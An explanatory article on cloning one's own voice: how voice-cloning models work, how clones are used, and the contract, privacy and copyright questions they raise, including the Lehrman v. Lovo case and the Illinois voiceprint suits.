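# Cloning One's Own Voice for Content: Consent, Ownership, Trademark and Audience Response

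## What is a clone of one's own voice, and how is it made?

A voice clone is software that produces new speech sounding like a particular real person. It is a form of text-to-speech, the technology that turns written words into audio in screen readers and spoken navigation, with added information about how that person sounds. Podcasters, narrators and actors now clone their own voices, usually by uploading recordings to a commercial service, and use the clones to produce lines they never recorded. US statutes and bills call such a product a digital replica, meaning a realistic computer-made copy of a person's voice or appearance.

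Cloning your own voice takes little effort in 2026. Half a minute of clear speech is enough for a recognisable likeness, and some of the software runs on a phone. The method affects how closely the clone matches the speaker and what remains on a company's servers afterwards.

### From text to sound

The steps in voice cloning are easiest to follow in a small system with published details. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloning model from the US company Zyphra that generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone or a MacBook Air.

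The software starts with the text, which it splits into short units from a fixed vocabulary, here of 8,192 entries. Some systems also need numbers and abbreviations spelled out as words beforehand. In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) tested their Turkish system on 96 sentences containing digits. The audio kept all the important details, such as amounts and dates, for 86 of the sentences with the spelling-out step and for none without it.

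Next, a separate program reduces a recording of the person to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how the voice sounds. ZONOS3-Mini's list has 192 numbers. Engineers train the program to tell speakers apart, so two clips of one person should give similar lists. They usually compare two embeddings, a and b, by cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which reaches 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

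The main model then generates the audio step by step, basing each step on the text, the speaker information and the audio so far. ZONOS3-Mini produces each second of speech in compressed form, as 15 frames of ten codes, each with 4,096 possible values. A decoder turns those 150 codes into a sound wave at 44,100 samples a second. The model needs so little speech from the person it copies because it learned the general relation between text and speech from 6.1 million hours of other people's speech.

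The cloning company ElevenLabs, in its explainer *Voice cloning*, describes a voice clone as "a representation of a voice, not a recording of it". The software does not splice together pieces of the speaker's recordings at any stage.

*Confucius4-TTS* (2026) sorts current systems into three groups by how they take in speaker information: some continue a transcribed clip of the speaker as if the new text were its next sentence, some use an embedding, and some place the clip's audio before the text as a prompt. A raw clip carries pacing and recording conditions along with the voice. ZONOS3-Mini accepts either a clip or an embedding, and Clark and colleagues found that embeddings gave the closer match, scoring 81.2 against 69.8 on a 100-point version of cosine similarity. According to the *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (2026), the 2,048-number embedding in Zyphra's previous model also held information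 besides the speaker's identity, including background noise, the placement of pauses and the exact words of the sample.

These similarity scores need some caution, because a clone can evidently score higher by matching one particular recording of a person, without sounding more like that person. In the ZONOS3-Mini tests, the clone scored 81.2, while genuine second recordings of the same speakers scored 73.8.

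### Instant cloning and fine-tuning

Services sell two kinds of clone, which differ in how they are made as well as in quality. An instant clone leaves the model unchanged. The service keeps the sample, or an embedding made from it, and gives it to the model each time the customer asks for speech. To make a fine-tuned clone, which many services market as "professional", the service trains the model further on the person's recordings, shifting its parameters towards that voice.

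Saygili and colleagues tested how sample length and background noise affect cloning on one system. Their instant clone accepts 3 to 30 seconds of audio. Similarity to the speaker rose from 0.56 with a 5-second sample to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. Longer samples made the output worse, and with a full minute, a speech recogniser got almost half the characters wrong. Background noise in the sample degraded the output similarly and made the model skip words.

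To make a fine-tuned clone, the same system uses one to five minutes of speech to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the shared base model. Training takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. Across four speakers, the adapters raised voice similarity from 0.65 to 0.77, and the character error rate also rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.6%. The gain in similarity is large enough to take seriously, but it was measured automatically and no panel of listeners has confirmed it.

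ElevenLabs asks for more audio. Its guide to *Instant voice cloning* recommends one to two minutes of good audio, and its *PVC step by step guide* (PVC is professional voice cloning) calls for at least 30 minutes and preferably two hours or more. The company's pages give different training times. The explainer gives the time in minutes, while the help page *What is the difference between Instant Voice Cloning and Professional Voice Cloning?* gives three to six hours and mentions a queue.

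Outsiders will find it hard to tell how much of that half hour is necessary. More audio does not always help. One of the Turkish speakers got a worse match from nearly ten minutes of speech (0.68) than from 78 seconds (0.72), and Saygili and colleagues suspect that recording in one session matters more than length. ElevenLabs likewise tells customers to keep the microphone position and volume constant.

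### What comes through and what gets lost

Cloning best preserves timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognisable whatever it says. Delivery is harder because an instant clone tends to repeat the manner of its sample. ElevenLabs warns that a voice cloned from calm narration may sound wrong in an angry scene. In *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated the same texts in the same voices from lively and from flat samples, and listeners preferred the speech made from lively samples by 75.7% to 19.2%. They then trained the model to fit its delivery to the text. This worked, but the voices became less like the originals. Automatic similarity in English fell from 0.72 to 0.59, and listeners also rated the likeness slightly lower.

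Voice clones reproduce accents less reliably than the sales pages suggest. According to another ElevenLabs page, *Voice cloning*, an instant clone makes "an educated guess" from what the model has already learned. That guess will probably be worse for speech that was rare in the training data. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents, using three commercial systems and about 20 seconds of speech from each person. The 67 listeners found that the clones of standard speakers were closer to the originals than those of accented speakers. They also found the clones easier to understand than the real recordings, especially for accented speakers, which suggests that the software had removed some of the accent.

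The same thing happens in English. Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, asked Scottish and Australian listeners to judge clones of speakers from their own regions. Both cloning systems reproduced the Scottish accents less well than the Australian ones. The test used only four voices, but Zhong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people distinguished real recordings of themselves from synthetic ones with 87% accuracy, mostly by accent and rhythm. Strangers may do much worse, so speakers are often best placed to notice what their own clones have lost.

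Yang and Zhong both tested clones made from short samples. Fine-tuning should preserve more of an accent, and ElevenLabs says it captures stylistic habits that instant cloning cannot reliably reproduce. ElevenLabs is describing its own more expensive product, but the claim is plausible because the extra training gives the model many examples of how the person speaks.

### What people do with their own clones

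The most modest use of a voice clone is to correct mistakes in a recording. A host who mispronounced a sponsor's name can replace the word without re-recording it. Clark and colleagues trained a version of their model for this by cutting short stretches out of recordings and having it fill the gaps from the surrounding speech. A speech recogniser had a somewhat higher error rate on the repaired sentences (13.6%) than on unedited ones put through the same audio compression (10.2%).

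Narration is a larger business. In its *Voice cloning* guide, BeyondWords, which produces audio for publishers, offers to narrate articles in cloned voices of a publisher's own journalists or podcast hosts, using ElevenLabs' technology. In dubbing, the clone speaks a language that the person may not know. The accent problem is then reversed, because the speaker's original accent tends to carry over into the new language. *Accent Analogy Guidance* (Cho and Lee, 2026) shows that the usual ways of suppressing the accent also make the voice sound less like the speaker's.

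Matthew McConaughey uses a clone of his voice for dubbing. Under an arrangement announced in 2025, ElevenLabs uses the clone to produce a Spanish audio edition of the actor's newsletter, *Lyrics of Livin'*. He does not speak Spanish, as Heise noted in *Matthew McConaughey and Michael Caine license their voices for AI company*. Unusually for a customer, he is also an investor in ElevenLabs. He has separately registered trademarks in clips of himself.

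Michael Caine's deal, announced at the same time, licenses his voice to others. ElevenLabs' *Announcing partnership with Sir Michael Caine to newly launched Iconic Marketplace* describes two outlets: an app called ElevenReader, which reads text aloud, and a marketplace where companies request access to famous voices for their projects. The marketplace launched with more than 25 other voices, including those of the late Maya Angelou and Alan Turing.

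The two agreements differ in who supplies the words. McConaughey's clone reads a translation of his own newsletter, while Caine's reads texts that other people choose. A podcast advertising arrangement falls between the two, because the advertiser wrote the script but the host could veto the result. Hosts on the sports network Blue Wire licensed clones of their voices for adverts in 2026, and each host reviewed the final audio before it aired, according to a press release on Podnews, *Creator's Voice AI Replicas from Blue Wire Podcasts Outperform Human Voice Ads* (2026).

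### A host who leaves her network

Suppose a podcast host works for five years for a network that records every episode. Towards the end, she uses a commercial service to train a clone of her voice on those episodes, and has it read adverts and correct mistakes. Then she leaves the network. A weekly forty-minute show produces more than 170 hours of recordings in five years, far more than any service asks for, although guests talk through part of it and someone would have to separate their voices from hers.

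Who has the clone now? The question has no single answer, because the word covers four things that the law treats differently.

Her voice is a trait of a living person. It goes with her when she leaves the network, and nobody can hand it over as a file. The recordings are particular performances, recorded on particular dates, and the network has copies in its archive.

The trained model is a set of numbers on the service's computers and contains none of her episodes. If it is an adapter, like the one in the Turkish system, it works only with the company's base model. An instant clone may involve no model trained on her voice, only a stored sample or an embedding. An embedding is a set of measurements of her voice, and such measurements can identify a speaker.

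The fourth thing is the generated audio, which includes the adverts and corrections the clone has already produced and anything it produces later. These are new sounds that she never made, though most listeners would say they were hearing her.

Each of the four can outlast the others. Saygili and colleagues report that their service deletes a customer's uploaded recordings seven days after training, while the adapter remains available to generate speech. Deleting the recordings therefore does not delete the clone. Deleting the clone would also give the host little protection, since anyone who has the archive of recordings can train a new one in minutes. An agreement that refers only to "the recordings" or only to "the voice" leaves it unclear what happens to most of the four.

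The podcaster Sanderson Jones had stopped making his show when someone broke into his account, moved the show to another hosting company, cloned his voice and kept publishing, as Podnews reported in *The cloned podcast that carried on publishing* (2026). The episodes had him saying things he would never say. They earned $1,293, which the hosting company eventually paid to Jones. The departing host has a harder problem than Jones did, because the network obtained its recordings legitimately and she made the clone herself.

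Several areas of law affect her position. Contract law enforces her agreements with the network and the cloning service, but a contract generally binds only those who made it. Copyright lets the owner of a recording stop others from copying it, but does not cover the sound of a voice itself. The right of publicity, which in the United States comes mostly from state law, gives a person control over commercial use of their name, image, voice and other marks of identity. Trademark law protects signs that identify the supplier of a product or service, and a sound can be such a sign. Privacy law limits what others may do with personal information, which under some statutes includes a voiceprint, a set of voice measurements that can identify the speaker. Many of the US lawsuits over cloned voices have so far produced only a ruling on a motion to dismiss, which is a defendant's request to end the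 case early. A judge who denies that motion decides only that the claim could succeed if the facts alleged are true.

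## What does a speaker agree to when a recording becomes a clone?

Speakers whose voices are cloned have usually agreed to something, such as recording a script for a fee or accepting a website's terms. The dispute is over whether they also agreed to let software speak new lines in their voice. Two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, raised that question in federal court in May 2024, when they sued the text-to-speech company Lovo.

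### Two jobs on Fiverr

The public account of what happened comes mostly from the actors. Judge J. Paul Oetken recounted it in *Opinion and Order* (2025) and had to assume it was true for his ruling.

Sage's job came first, in October 2019, when a user called "tomlsg" contacted her through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work. She asked what the recordings were for, and he replied that they were test scripts for radio adverts, for internal use only, which "will not require rights of any sort". She asked him to confirm that nobody would broadcast them, and he repeated his answer. Sage delivered the recordings and received $400. The actors allege that "tomlsg" was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders.

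"User25199087", whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as a Lovo employee, contacted Lehrman in May 2020. The employee told him that the recordings were for "research purposes only" and that the research was internal and academic. Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that the scripts would not be used for any other purpose. He also asked whether anyone would rearrange the script, and the employee confirmed that nobody would. He sent the files, for $1,200, only after getting these assurances.

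In July 2023 the two actors listened to an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk*, part of which was narrated by an artificial voice they thought identical to Lehrman's. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had cooperated on the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was selling the voice under the name "Kyle Snow". The actors then found that Lovo was also selling a clone of Sage's voice as "Sally Coleman", and that it had played her original recordings next to the clone in a 2020 pitch to investors. They believe that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice and that customers may have used it in thousands of projects.

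The actors' lawyers wrote to Lovo that August. Lovo acknowledged that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings, but called its use of them "fully permissioned". It also said that sales were negligible and that it had taken the voices down. The actors allege that both voices stayed available.

Lehrman was more careful than most freelancers would be, but his questions addressed an older risk. He asked about the scripts and whether someone might replay or rearrange them, whereas a clone generates new sound. On a narrow reading, Lovo could have kept its promise about the scripts while selling a clone of his voice to thousands of strangers. The promise about purpose protects him better, because a commercial product is hard to describe as internal academic research.

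### Why the contract claims went ahead

Oetken let the contract claims proceed in July 2025. The actors had described an ordinary bargain in which Lovo's people offered to buy recordings, the actors agreed on the condition that Lovo limit how it used them, Lovo's people accepted, and the actors exchanged the files for money.

Lovo's main objection was that nobody had signed anything. New York's Statute of Frauds makes certain agreements void without a signed document, including those that the parties cannot complete within a year. The actors replied that their contracts concerned only the delivery of recordings, which took days. Oetken disagreed and applied the rule because the promises they wanted to enforce were limits on use with no end date.

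He then found that the Fiverr messages could satisfy it. They were in writing and covered the recordings, the price and the restrictions. New York law accepts electronic messages and treats "any symbol" as a signature if the sender means to be bound by it, so a screen name was enough, even though Lovo's people had hidden their real names.

Fiverr's own terms of service could fill any gaps. Lovo also relied on these terms, because they begin by giving a buyer all rights in the delivered work. But the next paragraph, on voice-over jobs, gives buyers only "basic rights" to use the work "forever and for any purpose except for commercials". A buyer who wants to promote a product or broadcast an advert has to pay for a higher tier, and Lovo conceded that it had not done so. Oetken thought it plausible that the voice-over paragraph overrode the general one, and that the chat messages narrowed Lovo's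 rights further.

The judge left open whether the documents would ultimately prove enough, which is a question of fact. In the same ruling, he allowed claims under New York's publicity and consumer protection laws but rejected the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, according to Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*.

The contract ruling is encouraging for anyone who lends their voice. A casual exchange of messages can bind a company, even if the speaker does not know who is on the other end. The same promises made by phone would probably have failed under the one-year rule, because there would have been no written record.

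### What the bankruptcy stopped

On 27 May 2026 Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. The filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts lawsuits against the company, the enforcement of earlier judgments, and any attempt to take or control its property, according to Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Judge Oetken paused the voice actors' suit the next day, shortly before a hearing on a further motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026).

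Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, so it evidently assigned little or no value to the actors' claims. Even if the actors eventually prove those claims, they and any other creditors could share at most about $245,000. The actors had hoped to represent every actor whose voice Lovo had used without permission, which would divide the money further.

The actors also risk having their clones sold, because a voice model is a file that another company might buy and a trustee's job is to find buyers. If Lovo still holds the two models and they count as its property, the stay prevents the actors from simply taking control of them.

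A speaker might try to avoid this with a clause that ends the licence if the company files for bankruptcy. Such clauses are generally unenforceable under US bankruptcy law, with exceptions for some personal contracts. A fixed end date or a duty to delete the model after each project is safer, because either can take effect while the company is still solvent.

### What the agreement should cover

The Fiverr messages addressed just one term, the purpose of the recordings, and did so fairly well, but a clone raises at least eleven more.

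| Term | What the speaker and the company should settle |
|---|---|
| Uses | Which kinds of work the clone may do, such as corrections, adverts or audiobooks |
| Words | Who writes the scripts, and which subjects or products are off limits |
| Languages | Whether the clone may speak languages the person does not know, and who checks the translation |
| Duration | When the company must stop generating new speech, and when it must withdraw old audio |
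| Territory | The countries in which the audio may appear |
| Pay | A fee by project, by minute or by year, and whether reuse earns more |
| Approval | Whether the speaker hears each item before release, and how long they have to object |
| Resale | Whether the company's customers or partners may use the clone |
| Other training | Whether the recordings may also train models that do not imitate the speaker |
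| Withdrawal | How the speaker can stop new speech, and how quickly |
| Deletion | Which files the company destroys: recordings, embedding, trained model, generated audio |
| Transfer | What a buyer of the company, or a bankruptcy trustee, may do with the clone |

A narrator who cares mainly about income may give up approval for a better fee, and territory matters little for a podcast that anyone can download. Resale and other training need the most care, because the speaker is least likely to notice a problem. Lehrman and Sage found out about Kyle Snow only because they happened to listen to one podcast episode. If a company adds someone's recordings to a general model's training data, there may never be an audible sign of it.

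Deletion needs exact wording. A contract that requires the company to "delete all recordings" would leave a trained clone in working order.

### What California and New York require

Both states passed laws in 2024 about contracts that let a digital replica take over a performer's work. California's AB 2602, codified as *Labor Code section 927* (Public.Law), makes a contract term unenforceable if it allows a replica to do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses, and was agreed without suitable representation for the performer. The representative can be a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, in which case the contract must also state the commercial terms "clearly and conspicuously", as National Law Review explains. It can also be a union whose collective agreement deals with digital replicas.

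A term is unenforceable only if it meets all three conditions, so the law is narrower than it first appears. A vague term is still enforceable if a suitable lawyer negotiated it. A harsh term is enforceable even without a lawyer, provided it is specific. For example, "the network may use the clone to read adverts for any sponsor, permanently and without further payment" describes the intended use quite well. A company can even leave out the description if its uses fit the rest of the contract and the character of the original performance, as Daily Journal points out. Of the twelve terms in the table, California law requires only the first, and only for people without representation.

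New York's law is almost the same. Under the official text, in New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025), an offending term is void as "contrary to public policy". As in California, the rest of the contract stands. Both laws took effect on 1 January 2025. New York defines a digital replica as a simulation so close that a layperson could not readily tell it from the real voice, according to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, General Obligations Law*. A poor clone may therefore fall outside the law, which could disadvantage speakers with strong regional accents, because their clones tend to be less faithful.

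The phrase about work the person "would otherwise have performed in person" leaves another gap. Matthew McConaughey, for example, would never have read his newsletter aloud in Spanish. A company that dubs a performer into a new language could argue that the clone doesn't replace any work the performer would have done.

Neither law would have helped Lehrman and Sage, even if it had been in force when they made their recordings. Both laws invalidate permissions that are too broad, and the Fiverr messages contained no permission to make a replica. Both also concern contracts for a person's services, so they probably don't cover the standard terms a podcaster accepts when she pays a company to clone her voice. A bill in Congress, the NO FAKES Act, would limit how long a licence for a digital replica could last.

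### What unions and companies ask for

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the two state laws as extending ideas about consent that the film and television industry had already worked out in contracts with SAG-AFTRA, the US performers' union.

Union agreements can go further than the statutes because the union also bargains over pay and control. In July 2025, SAG-AFTRA members ratified the Interactive Media Agreement, which covers video games and requires consent and disclosure when a company uses a digital replica. It also lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike, so they can stop a studio from using their voices to keep production going. Under the union's 2024 deal with Narrativ, an online marketplace for voice advertising, performers set their own price, at or above the union minimum, and an advertiser needs their consent for every advert.

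Cloning companies ask for much less detail. Before Google's Instant Custom Voice clones a voice, the speaker must record a statement that they own the voice and that "I consent to Google using this voice to create a synthetic voice model". The wording appears in Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against the company. Google also reviews each planned use to check that the voice actor has given adequate consent.

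The recorded statement is good evidence that a real person agreed to the creation of a voice model, but of little else on the list. It doesn't specify who may use the model, for what, or for how long. Those terms have to come from other documents, and when Google's customer is a studio or a network, the speaker may not be a party to all of them.

In its terms, Lovo promised paying subscribers "full commercial rights" in everything they generated, including audiobooks and adverts. According to the actors, the company had bought their recordings for internal use only. Subscribers had no way of knowing this, and someone who used the Kyle Snow voice for an audiobook could have been using the voice of an actor who had never agreed to narrate it. Customers who license a synthetic voice therefore have their own reason to ask what the original speaker signed.

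### When voice data needs its own consent

A company can have a contract that permits a clone and still breach privacy law. The strictest US rules come from Illinois, whose Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) took effect in 2008. Before collecting a person's voiceprint, a company must tell them in writing what the voiceprint is for and how long it will be kept, and must obtain a written release. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. The Act forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from a voiceprint, even with the person's consent.

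BIPA does not define "voiceprint", so courts have had to decide when a recording becomes one. Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, an analysis by a company that sells compliance services, compares the two main cases. In a 2022 ruling about an automated McDonald's drive-through, the court held that features such as pitch, volume and accent do not identify anyone when taken separately. The claim survived because the customer alleged that the system combined these measurements to recognise returning customers.

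The other case, *Delgado v. Meta*, concerns voice messages on Facebook and Messenger. Meta argued that it had collected only recordings. In May 2026 the judge refused to rule for Meta without a trial because she found a real factual dispute over whether Meta could identify the plaintiff from her recordings, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026). The plaintiff did not have to show that Meta had ever identified her. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns employers that they run the same risk if they process voice data in a way that could identify people, whatever they use it for.

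That reasoning comes close to covering cloning services, since speaker embeddings distinguish one person from another. A service that makes an embedding of an Illinois resident's voice would be wise to treat it as a voiceprint. No court has yet settled exactly when an embedding counts as one.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, and a company needs one of six legal grounds to use it. Consent is one ground and performing a contract with the person is another, so a service can usually clone a customer's voice at her request without a separate consent form. The company needs a further ground to use the recording to train its other models, because she did not order that training.

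The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data that a company processes in order to identify someone uniquely, and these usually require explicit consent. Whether they apply depends on the company's purpose, whereas the judge in *Delgado* looked at what the company's systems could do. The stricter rules probably cover a service that compares voice embeddings to check a customer's identity, but probably not one that uses the same embeddings only to generate speech.

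Consent is easier to withdraw under European law. Where a company relies on consent, the person can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing was. What the company did before the withdrawal remains lawful. The person can also ask for erasure, and that right may well cover the clone itself. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, cited a model fine-tuned to mimic one person's voice as an example of one that cannot count as anonymous.

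Broad consent can also defeat a speaker's claim. In September 2026 a judge dismissed a separate voiceprint suit against Meta under California law after finding that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data, as Kimery (2026) reported in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*.

### The narrators' suits against Google and Meta

In May 2026, a group of Illinois voice professionals filed nine related lawsuits, which Yelovets discusses in *When a voice becomes data*. The defendants include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Law360's *Marin et al v. Alphabet, Inc. et al* (2026) also lists ElevenLabs.

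The seven plaintiffs in the Google case include Yohance Lacour, whose podcast *You Didn't See Nothin'* won a Pulitzer Prize, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. They allege that Google trained its speech models on hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings and extracted the speakers' voiceprints without notice or a release. They are also suing under the Illinois right of publicity law. Google's consent statement is central to their argument because, they say, it proves that Google knew how to ask permission and chose to ask only the people whose voices it was paying for.

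The plaintiffs want the court to order Google to destroy the models or retrain them without the disputed data. They argue that ordinary deletion would not be enough because the voiceprints are now part of the models' parameters. As evidence, they cite Google research in which the compressed codes for a sound wave capture "speaker characteristics", along with the words and the recording conditions. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a model can learn from many thousands of voices without keeping anything that would identify one of them.

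The plaintiffs also have trouble showing that their recordings were in the training data. They allege this "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but cannot yet prove it, and they acknowledge that the companies have not revealed all their sources. In the complaint against Meta, they argue that their recordings match a "profile" of training data that Meta has described in public documents, according to MediaPost's *Voice Actors Sue Tech Companies Over AI Training*.

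Google and Meta asked the courts to dismiss the cases in late July 2026 (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026). Google says that it trains on licensed YouTube content, and that the complaint contains no facts showing that Google extracted voiceprints or produced a voice the public would recognise, according to Drecksler's short summary, *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026). Meta likewise argues that nothing supports the claim that it used these particular recordings. The court had not ruled on Google's motion when Kaamel described it, and Yelovets wrote on 20 October 2026 that the allegations remained unproven.

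The companies' objection has some force, because the Illinois plaintiffs can't point to a named product that sounds like them. Lehrman and Sage could point to two, and Lovo admitted where the voices came from. But only the companies know what they trained on, and if courts demand proof of that at the start, hardly anyone will be able to bring such a case.

Google refers to licensed YouTube content, but the uploader accepts YouTube's terms, and a podcast's uploader is often a producer or a network. BIPA requires a release from the speaker or the speaker's legal representative, so if Google did extract voiceprints, a licence from the uploader would not clearly satisfy the Act.

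### The podcast host's agreements

A host who leaves her network after five years probably signed her contract with it before the clone existed. She first needs to find out who clicked to accept the cloning service's terms. If she opened the account, she can close it or take it with her. If the network opened it, the network controls the model, and she may have only recorded a consent statement.

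Suppose her contract lets the network use her recordings "in any form and for any purpose". The network might argue that this includes training a clone. In California or New York, that argument could fail. Even if the clause covers clones, it hardly describes the use specifically, so it is probably unenforceable for anything the clone performs unless she had a suitable lawyer or union. The network also has no written permission for a clone if the clause does not cover one. Its best reply is that the clone reads adverts much as she always did, and so falls under the exception for uses that fit the contract and the original performance. It could also argue that the clone is not taking her place, because she would not have read the adverts after leaving anyway. Courts have yet to settle either point.

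She let the network use the clone while she worked there, and a court might well infer permission for those adverts. It is much less clear that the permission continued after her job ended.

She would do better to settle this before she leaves. A reasonable agreement might let the network keep existing episodes and adverts online and, for three more months, use the clone to correct mistakes in episodes she recorded, if she approves each correction. It would rule out new adverts and require the network to have the service delete the sample, the embedding and any adapter, and to send her the service's confirmation. The most important clause would forbid the network to train another voice model on the archive or let anyone else do so, because otherwise it could replace the deleted clone in an afternoon. She should also ask the network to make any buyer of the archive accept the same terms, since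 the network's promise alone is unlikely to bind a buyer.

If the network will not sign a formal document, a written promise from someone with authority to make it is still worth having. If her producer once wrote in a chat, "we'll only ever use it for fixing mistakes", then given the Lovo ruling, she should save a copy before she loses access to her work account.

Privacy law gives her some rights that do not depend on the network's goodwill. If she lives in Illinois and the service made a voiceprint, the service needed a release from her, even if the network was the paying customer. If she lives in the European Union and the service relied on her consent, she can withdraw it and ask for the clone to be erased, though the network would still have five years of recordings.

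## Who owns the recordings, the model and the audio it produces?

The network can keep those five years of recordings because it probably owns the copyright in them. US copyright protects original works recorded in a lasting form, such as a page or an audio file, so it covers each episode. It does not cover the host's voice, because a voice is an ability to make sounds and not a particular series of them. In the voice actors' suit against Lovo, Judge Oetken wrote that copyright does not extend to something "as abstract and intangible as a 'voice'". He relied on an earlier decision about 50 Cent, which distinguished the recognisable sound of the rapper's voice from the recordings that contain it.

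So nobody, including the host, owns a copyright in her voice. She can't sell one, so the network didn't get one from a clause giving it "all copyrights".

### Who owns a recording

An employer owns what its employees create as part of their jobs. US law calls this a work made for hire and treats the employer as the author, so a salaried host never owns her episodes and the network needs no extra paperwork. Whatever the job title, courts decide who is an employee by looking at facts such as who controls the work, who provides the equipment and whether the company pays benefits and payroll tax.

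A freelance host initially owns her own performance, often jointly with the producer who recorded and edited it. A show the network commissioned from her is a work made for hire only if both sides signed a document saying so and the show belongs to one of nine categories in the Copyright Act. The categories include parts of films and contributions to collective works such as magazines, but not sound recordings as such. A careful network therefore also has the host sign a transfer of copyright.

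Fiverr's terms of service called delivered work "work-for-hire" and, in case that failed, transferred the copyright to the buyer. Oetken read the voice-over paragraph as plausibly letting the actors keep their copyright, so he didn't have to decide the harder question of whether clicking to accept a website's terms counts as signing a transfer. One federal appeals court has suggested, without deciding, that it might not.

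The two actors were lucky in this respect. In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (the right of publicity), the law professor Tushnet quotes Oetken's description of ordinary voice-over work, in which the clients "then own" the recordings. An actor who has worked on those terms has no copyright claim against a company that uses the recordings to clone her voice. Her former client might have a claim, but that client may be the company doing the cloning.

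An owner must also register a US work before suing for copyright infringement. Lehrman and Sage registered their recordings after filing their lawsuit, then added the copyright claims in September 2024, and Judge Oetken accepted that sequence. The delay probably still cost them money, because an owner who registers after the infringement began generally can't recover legal fees or the fixed sums that the Copyright Act offers in place of proven losses.

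### Why the law permits imitation

Copyright in a sound recording is narrower than copyright in a book or a song. Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the owner can stop others from duplicating, rearranging or remixing the actual sounds in the recording. The owner can't stop "an independent fixation of other sounds", even if those sounds "imitate or simulate" the original (OpenJurist, *17 USC 114*). Congress adopted this rule in 1971, when it first gave sound recordings federal copyright, according to the University of Oregon textbook chapter *Sound Recordings*.

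A band can therefore re-record a hit note for note, with a singer who mimics the original, and the record label has no claim. The songwriter does have a claim, because the song has a separate copyright. Likewise, anyone may imitate how a narrator sounds, but using the imitation to read the narrator's copyrighted script without permission is copying the script.

A voice clone generates new sounds, so section 114(b) permits its output. Oetken treated copying during training as a separate question from the sound of the output. He did not discuss a respectable counterargument: a human impersonator only listens to a recording, but someone who makes a clone feeds it into a computer, and the resulting speech is hardly "independent" of it. Oetken's approach fits the statute better, because section 114(b) depends on the sounds in the two recordings, not on how the imitator learned to make them.

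### The copyright rulings in *Lehrman v. Lovo*

The actors made four copyright claims, which Oetken decided on 10 July 2025.

| Claim | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Lovo played one of Sage's own recordings to promote its product | Survived |
| Lovo trained its software on both actors' recordings | Dismissed, with permission to amend |
| The speech of the two clones infringed the recordings | Dismissed for good |
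| Lovo contributed to infringement by customers who used the clones | Dismissed for good |

Sage's claim was the simplest because it involved no AI. It concerned YouTube videos and the 2020 presentations, where Lovo appeared to concede playing part of her recording. Fiverr's basic licence did not cover such promotion. The ruling did not decide whether Lovo had infringed, and Lovo could still have argued fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed copying. Tushnet notes that defendants who copy something to compare it with their own product generally win such cases. Even if Sage had won, her victory would have covered only a short clip and left the clone on sale.

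The claim about the clones' speech failed under section 114(b). Oetken called the output "imperfect mimicry" and noted that the actors had never accused Lovo's software, Genny, of reproducing their recordings exactly. In a footnote, he left open whether the result would differ if a clone copied a recording perfectly, with the same words and the same sound. The claim about customers also failed, because contributory infringement requires an actual infringement. He refused permission to amend either claim because more facts would not have overcome the legal obstacle.

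The training claim failed because the actors never explained what training was, though they repeatedly alleged in their complaint that Lovo had used the recordings to "train Genny". Oetken thought this might be easy to fix. Since the actors could not see Lovo's code, he allowed them to rely on public information about how such software works.

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, alleging that Lovo turned the recordings into spectrograms, which are charts of a sound's energy at each frequency over time. The complaint also alleges that Lovo trained the software to produce matching speech, going back to the recordings hundreds of thousands or millions of times, and built a separate neural network for each actor. Pollock Cohen's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025), a brief by the actors' lawyers, compares the spectrograms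 to a change of file format, like the conversion of CDs to MP3s that a New York court treated as copying in 2000.

Lovo replied in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that a spectrogram contains no "actual sounds", and that anything generated from one is the kind of imitation the judge had already allowed. The first point looks weak because text-to-speech systems of the kind the actors describe routinely turn spectrograms back into audio, and the owner's rights extend to copies that "directly or indirectly recapture" the sounds. Lovo would also have had to load the audio files into a computer before it could make spectrograms from them.

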